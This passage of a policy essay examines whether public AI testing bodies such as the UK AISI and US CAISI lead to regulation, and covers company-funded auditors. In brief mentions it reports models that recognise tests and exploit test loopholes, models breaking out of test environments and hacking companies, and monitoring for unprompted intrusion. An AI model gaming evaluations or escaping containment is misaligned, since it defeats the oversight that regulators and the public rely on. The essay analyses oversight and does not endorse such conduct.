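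In September 2026, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. In October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a bill on advanced models. He also argued that no country can deal with the problem alone because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly.

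The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 and has promised to pass it. According to the Prime Minister's Office paper *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill tightens security rules for health, energy and water services, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Like the EU's two network security directives, it applies mainly to the organisations that attackers target. Ministers have said they will consider using the bill and the rules around it to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect essential services from AI systems that escape human control. They have not settled the details, including whether AI developers would have any of these duties.

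In the Cabinet Office's October announcement, Narayan told those developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but no British law lets him or the institute enforce that.

### Seventeen days without access

The institute relies on companies to show it unreleased models voluntarily. For a while this worked very well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in July that AISI had been the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Beaumont said developers keep cooperating because the institute's tests are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". The government has also signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI.

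In September 2026 the institute's good work was not enough to guarantee it access to new models. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports an American official's explanation that the companies are American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

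The administration then changed its mind, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the same day that the institute was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the first report of the request and the return of access. They conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, and note that only legislation could give it the power to demand models.

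Such a power probably would not have helped in September. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law that required testing before a model went on sale in Britain would not have applied. Parliament could write a wider law that covered any developer with offices in Britain, but an American company might then face contradictory instructions from two governments. The institute was weak here because it depended on a foreign government more than on the companies. This does not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because there is no sign that the companies sought the restriction.

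### Staff from the companies

AISI also depends on AI companies for staff. AI Directory reports that AISI's technical staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Few other employers could have taught them how advanced models behave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it a success that AISI has attracted them with lower salaries than companies pay.

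People who expect to return to a company may hesitate to embarrass it. The same worry applies to those in charge. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, and when he became chair he agreed to sell his personal holdings in those building the kind of models he would oversee. Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister but never worked there, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025.

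The institute presents its staff's industry background as a strength, and Beaumont praises a team with "direct experience of the frontiers of AI". Not all its leaders have come from industry, since Beaumont himself came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The vulnerabilities the institute has reported are also some evidence that its staff don't go easy on former employers, although developers benefit from learning about those flaws before criminals do. Recommending that a company delay a profitable release would be a harder test of independence, and the institute has no power to enforce such a recommendation.

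### Why the experts have not produced a law

The institute has the government's attention. Jade Leung was already the prime minister's AI adviser when she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November the institute's directors warned Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

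Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. He credited the institute, other leaders and the AI companies with prompting his statement, according to a transcript published by one of the MPs, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He proposed four principles, including rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, possibly based inside the companies. This is the strongest evidence so far that AISI is helping to create the conditions for regulation. As a defensive agency, it gathered knowledge for three years, its leaders acted as bureaucratic champions, and the prime minister adopted their warning.

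Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he did not announce a law. The principles are meant to lead to an agreement among the G20 countries, whose leaders Britain will host in November 2027, though Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long.

In his October speech, Narayan argued that institutions matter as much as laws. He said that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate with four inspectors. However, an Act of Parliament allowed those inspectors to enter a mill without its owner's consent. AISI has far more experts but no comparable right. The factory inspectorate supports the view that a law needs expertise, but it gives no reason to think that building expertise will lead to a law.

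The institute may have partly substituted for a law, though the usual signs of complacency are missing. Its funding has grown, and Burnham responded to its warning within a day. But under Kyle's 2024 plan, the main duty in the bill would have been to submit models for testing, and the leading companies were already doing so voluntarily. Ministers therefore gave up little by waiting, at least until September 2026. Even after that month's interruption, some proposals do not involve giving the institute the power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, and that it do more research on verification, both of which it could do without that power.

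The AI assurance industry could eventually support compulsory testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British industry with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. Campaigners also use the institute to argue for regulation. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) cites AISI's research and its influence abroad as reasons for Britain to lead negotiations on a ban. This suggests that the institute has not simply made people less worried about AI.

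Economic policy and relations with Washington explain the delay better. The government reportedly held the bill back in 2025 because of investment and the Trump administration, and enlarged it because of copyright. More testers could not have resolved any of these issues. Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, two Oxford researchers, wrote in the New Statesman (2025) that the government hesitated for fear of "hobbling a potential cash cow". Just Security criticised Kyle for sounding like the technology industry when he complained about "blockers" to growth. His department's first priority in 2025–26 was growth and prosperity, and AISI came under its third, technology people can trust.

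American opposition was also public. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham called for global AI standards at the United Nations in September 2026, hours after President Trump told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public that week.

The American position has since softened. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If Washington was the main obstacle, a British bill should now be easier to introduce, but two months is too short to tell. If the government introduces one, AISI's influence will probably be clearest in the bill's technical content. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

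## The US federal AI testing centre, CAISI

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, is a small office in the Commerce Department. Like AISI, it has staff who know how to evaluate AI models, and it depends on companies to submit their models voluntarily. But in June 2026 the US government forced two advanced models off the market, which the British government has not done. If public expertise leads to restriction, we would expect CAISI's experts to have contributed to that decision.

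### Origins, staff and money

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump took office in 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The new administration had criticised Biden's oversight of AI but kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped the word "safety" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

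In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it test some of their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still secret. It also tests foreign models and has published reports on the weaknesses of those made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. No law requires CAISI to do any of this, and neither the government nor the companies have to act on its findings.

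The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) puts CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30. Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. Until the summer, they included Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026, and a loan from a government technology fund added about $5 million. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has called it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad, such as AISI.

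### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It could help hospitals and banks repair their systems, but also help attackers break in. The German Marshall Fund attributes the administration's new interest in oversight to Mythos and the coming midterm elections. Nearly twice as many voters had a negative view of AI as a positive one, and a group of Trump supporters led by Steve Bannon wanted the government to vet new models. In early May Kevin Hassett, who runs the White House National Economic Council, said that companies should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The government did not need CAISI to discover what Mythos could do, because Anthropic had already announced it.

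CAISI was poorly prepared to take on more work. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department also removed the details of CAISI's new testing agreements from its website without explanation.

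On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. As the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days of classified testing before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA run the process, design the tests of a model's skill at cyberattack, and decide which models are capable enough to need them. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The order also invested in resilience by creating a clearinghouse where AI developers and infrastructure operators can work together to find and fix software flaws.

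An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review. Trump postponed signing it because he worried it would slow American companies down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, reportedly opposed the order until the White House cut the review period to 30 days.

The government had reason to rely on the NSA, which has intelligence about foreign hackers and far more cybersecurity staff than CAISI. Its choice of the Treasury and CISA is harder to defend, because the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead, and CISA had lost about a third of its workforce. The government gave CAISI a minor role even though it had already completed more than 40 model evaluations.

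The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Findings can persuade legislators only if legislators hear about them, so this blocked one of the main ways a testing centre might lead to regulation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards.

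### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, probably because it could not check each user's nationality. The order applied to one company and set no general rule, but it was binding and blocked a model, which no earlier American measure on AI had done.

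CAISI seems to have had very little to do with the order. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff appear to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued the order, apparently had less influence than they did. The Brennan Center reports that the order apparently followed another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The testing process that Trump had ordered ten days earlier did not exist yet.

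CAISI's tests may have confirmed the other company's warning, and the details of what officials read that week are not public. But nothing suggests that the decision depended on the tests. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

The government soon influenced a second release. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting access at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch. Transformer describes CAISI's part in this release as peripheral too. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such reviews but did not publish it.

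The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, even though the June order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing". OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree to a request. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but objects that a president can now decide in secret which companies may release a model and who gets it first.

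Kapoor and Narayanan had expected restrictions to tempt presidents because a president can impose them alone, and the Mythos order fits that prediction well. The order required hardly any expertise in AI. It relied on a legal power over exports that the Commerce Department had long held for other reasons. In the capacity-building argument, a shortage of experts is an obstacle to restriction, but the shortage did not prevent this order in June 2026.

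The lack of expert involvement is clearer in how the restriction worked. The Brennan Center calls the ban chaotic and its national security grounds vague. Without a published test, other developers could not know what would get a model banned or what would get the ban lifted. A government can block one model on a tip, but to treat ten models from five companies consistently, it would need people who can measure how dangerous each one is.

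### CAISI's champions

CAISI's treatment in June prompted some people to defend it. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together. He did not ask for any new duties on American developers.

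The day before, the House Science Committee had voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" for the work the bill would assign to CAISI. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a larger sum.

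The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and help it recruit, but leave testing voluntary. It also calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more powers and whether it should leave NIST. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In August a group of senators wrote to the administration about access to new models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they asked for a law setting out a "competitiveness-enhancing" process for evaluating them. They wanted the government to be able to act quickly against genuine risks, but also wanted companies and their customers to know the rules, so that people would keep buying American models. OpenAI, too, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

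Most of the people who want CAISI or a successor to restrict companies are outside this group. The Brennan Center wants Congress to consider an independent authority that would test advanced models and perhaps license them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary legal power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Both are reacting to the Mythos order as well as to the dangers of AI. They want a law both to give the government power over AI companies and to limit how this president uses the power he has already claimed.

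CAISI therefore has supporters in both parties, in industry and in think tanks, much like the varied networks behind Carpenter's successful agencies. So far they have not deterred the White House from interfering with it. This may be partly because its work is known mainly to specialists, and partly because its supporters want different things from it. For example, a senator who values CAISI for exposing flaws in Chinese models has little reason to defend its power to block American ones.

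Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might rise suddenly after "some scary thing happens". If he is right, the added capacity would come after an incident.

### Three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI that Congress had by early December. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

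| Bill | What the regulator would do | Who would test models | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan, Democrat; revised in November) | Set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, receive incident reports and license private verifiers | Private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat; December) | Run a licensing system for advanced models | Private verifiers | The government, by refusing approval before release |
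| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican; draft) | Enforce safety standards, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how that version would have let the government block a model. The largest developers would each have to hire a private verifier with a government licence. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk, defined much as in California's law, would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A longer order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.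 The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that broke an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

The July version also made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have made it harder to issue an improvised order like the one against Mythos on those grounds, though the Commerce Department might still have cited foreign access separately. Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. Obernolte is no longer a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

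Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require a company to get permission before releasing a model, whereas FRONTIER would let the company release it unless the Secretary stops it. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's requirement would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest and need the most public expertise. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could make a developer set and keep to limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

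CAISI's 20 to 30 employees could not do all this, even for a handful of companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Part of that time would presumably be spent hiring staff and writing standards, and a CAISI several times larger might need less of it. The American case's best support for the capacity-building argument is that spending on testers now could shorten the wait between a law's passage and the first inspection, even if it does little to get the law passed.

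FRONTIER has a similar weakness. The July version assigned most of its duties to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the bill established this post in a single line of its definitions. The bill gave the Under Secretary no budget and no special power to hire experts.

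Sponsors will have to reintroduce all three proposals in the new Congress in January unless they pass before then. Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump could veto any of the proposals, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

### Why the sponsors chose the Commerce Department

CAISI's presence in the Commerce Department might explain why all three bills put the regulator there. The early history of FRONTIER supports this. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would have formally established CAISI within the department, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. CAISI would have received accident reports from developers and licensed the private verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.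 The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

The sponsors then dropped CAISI from the July bill, which gives a new Under Secretary in the same department nearly all the duties that the draft had given to CAISI's director. In doing so, they passed over the experts who already worked there. Fall and Christiano had both just left, so the sponsors may have lost confidence in the centre. They may also have wanted a more senior official in charge.

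An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (December 2024), would also have created a new office in the Commerce Department, although the AI Safety Institute had been operating there for a year.

Committee politics is another possible explanation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Trahan and Obernolte both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles many technology bills. The Commerce Department's control over exports also adds to its appeal, since its Secretary has already blocked a model.

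In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing before release, run by the Energy Department rather than CAISI, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department because they worry that the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, may not put safety first.

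CAISI's existence probably influenced the SAFE AI Act, which gives it new powers by name, but its influence on the other two is doubtful. The sponsors did not mention CAISI among their reasons for legislating in the first place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. Trahan, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, wanted Congress to act "before the next major incident". CAISI could not have published findings about the summer's incidents even if it had any.

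### Reporting to the White House

By autumn CAISI was also losing its independence within the government. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal.

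The Associated Press account published by ABC News on 8 November relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also running CAISI as acting director.

Critics of the arrangement feared the White House would let politics affect decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or would soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since CAISI had little influence in June, when it was further from him. But an office that gains influence by pleasing the president may find it hard to give him unwelcome findings.

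The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks, and it promised continued American leadership. Trump had also signed a voluntary safety accord with leading companies in September, but the administration had not said how it would check that the companies complied.

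### Political control and industry influence

Most of the changes to CAISI in 2026 were acts of political control. The White House removed its director, gave the new testing process to other agencies, stopped its reports and began supervising its staff. The industry did not ask for a weaker CAISI, at least in public. OpenAI wanted more support for it, and Budd argued that publishing its work helped American companies.

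Companies influenced the policy around CAISI. Their objections helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and Sacks, an investor who no longer held his White House post, took part in the decisions about both the executive order and Mythos. A company's warning apparently set off the order against Anthropic, and if that company was a competitor, it gained from the result. These episodes come closer to capture, but the companies were lobbying the president and his staff, who made the decisions. Carpenter and Moss would also ask whether the policy moved away from the public interest. Shortening the review might have done that, but blocking a model that foreign hackers could misuse might have served the public, whatever the informant's motives.

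Companies are also lobbying Congress. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If Congress passed a similar bill, the evidence of capture would be stronger, because the draft and its author are both known.

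The halt to CAISI's reports is the hardest episode to classify. Budd's letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* story that linked the halt to national security concerns. Those concerns are a reasonable ground for withholding details of how to misuse a model, but the halt also spares American developers some embarrassment. It would look like capture if there were evidence that a developer had asked for it, but none has emerged.

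A statute would protect CAISI from some of this but not all of it, since CISA's statute did not prevent the cuts to CISA's staff. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would also give the power to block a model to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

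## Company-funded resilience and company-hired auditors

AI companies also pay for defences against AI harm, and six of them have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Like public spending, this money trains experts and gives organisations a stake in AI policy. But companies choose whom they pay and have little reason to keep paying people who lobby for limits on their products.

### What the companies pay for

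In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for health research and technical work on AI resilience. It did not say how it would divide the money. At the time the foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI, and nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. The value of that stake depends on OpenAI's commercial prospects, so a law that kept OpenAI's best models off the market could leave the foundation with less to spend on resilience.

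Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it announced Mythos. It gave companies such as Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase early access to the model so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

Anthropic chose the partners, and they can spend the credits only on Anthropic's models. The programme probably makes the partners safer, but it also gives them a reason to oppose any rule that would take Mythos away. They might still support rules about who else gets access, because a criminal with the same model could find the same flaws. Companies in this position would be more likely to ask for staged release than for a ban.

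### Resilience that suits the company

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework that Gandhi and colleagues had designed for countries. They wanted to measure how companies that deploy AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, affect society's ability to withstand failures. Their version has 16 indicators in four groups:

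- Four indicators cover vulnerability, such as how widely a company deploys agents and how much the agents may do without approval.
- Four cover coping, such as whether somebody can halt an agent and repair the damage.
- Six cover adaptation, including public incident reports, outside testing and risk levels that the company has promised not to exceed.
- Two cover lasting changes to society, such as supplying defensive AI tools to others.

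The researchers tried the framework only on Microsoft. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 passages by indicator, but did not give the company a score.

Microsoft's documents offered the most where resilience matched the company's product strategy, as with security software, tests of agents' abilities, and systems that give each agent a verifiable identity. They offered much less on measures that could cost the company money or expose it to blame, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed by agents, and detailed incident reports. For example, Microsoft counts a model that could fully automate AI research as a critical risk, but such a model would face "further review and mitigations" rather than a ban on release.

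Microsoft may do more or less than its public documents describe. The researchers expect companies with similar incentives to show similar gaps, but they have not tested this. If they are right, company-funded resilience will be weakest in the areas that matter most to a regulator, who needs incident reports and a way to stop a model far more than another security product.

Simons and colleagues also write that technology companies have adopted the word "resilience" in promoting their philanthropy and their "anti-regulation stances". They make this claim in one background sentence and do not analyse the documents they cite for it. One of those documents is Microsoft's 2024 announcement of a Societal Resilience Fund, a $2 million programme with OpenAI that mainly paid for public education about AI. A company can fund such work and oppose regulation without using the work as an argument against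 regulation.

The companies' record on legislation is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later asked California to strengthen SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks and for any tendency to break into systems unprompted. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

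The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team, hire its own external auditor and announce a process for introducing technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

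A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time, give it a narrow task and truthfully report that it had kept its promise.

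The task force has used stronger language. In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The June order against Anthropic makes this threat more credible. But no published rule sets a penalty for breaching the accord, so the consequences would depend on how the president felt about the company.

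The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Legislators could use it as a first draft, and the companies would find it awkward to call audits unworkable after paying for them for a year. But the companies could also cite the accord as a reason to wait, since it gave them a voluntary alternative to the binding standards and compulsory independent audits that 20 advocacy and research groups had asked Senate leaders for less than two weeks earlier.

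### What a hired auditor can see and publish

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to its own employees'. METR will publish its results, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models or practices, with less access and less freedom to publish.

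METR has used its freedom to criticise its host, Anthropic. In October 2026 it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In November METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves legislators with little means of checking METR's conclusion.

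CAISI, a public body, has had less freedom to publish than METR. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position than either because the law requires developers to give it access. An inspector's access depends mainly on having such a legal right, which public employees don't automatically have.

Public and private assessors also face different threats to their independence. The White House, but no company, could remove CAISI's director. A private auditor has little to fear from the White House but may lose a client after an unwelcome report. Private food safety auditors have long faced this conflict of interest. In 2008 an inspector paid by the Peanut Corporation of America rated its Georgia factory "superior" months before investigators traced a deadly *Salmonella* outbreak to it. State inspectors did not depend on the company for fees, but at that time they had no right to see its test records.

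In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of assessment organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's most trusted staff and full control over what they write. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security or privacy. Payment could not depend on the findings, funding would have to continue after a critical report, and evaluators would need protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

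The signatories also say that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition, because in December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. Anthropic has looser criteria, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria while still earning a good deal from the partnership.

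Better terms would not make AI models easier to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes AI systems changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Public inspectors would face the same problem, but a law could delay release until they had finished, whereas an auditor under the accord has no power to delay it.

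### Anthropic's draft bill

A law could require audits and still leave them weak. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in autumn 2026 would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. But Hashim points out that FRONTIER would license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not prevent this, because the draft would never let it set standards for evaluators.

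The department also could not block a model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

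The draft would override state laws on advanced AI, including those of California and New York. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stricter rules would then need another act of Congress.

Hashim accepts that some of the draft's provisions are better than FRONTIER's, including those on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He attributes the rest to how the administration treated Anthropic. An improvised order had just forced two of its models offline, so Anthropic would naturally want a judge to hear the government's case first. That is a reasonable safeguard against abuse of power, but the draft would make it just as hard for a careful regulator to stop a dangerous model.

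Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. The draft is still good evidence of what a company might ask for when it supports audits. Under the draft, a company would have to pay for an evaluator and in return would gain protection from state laws and federal orders.

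### Auditors as a lobby

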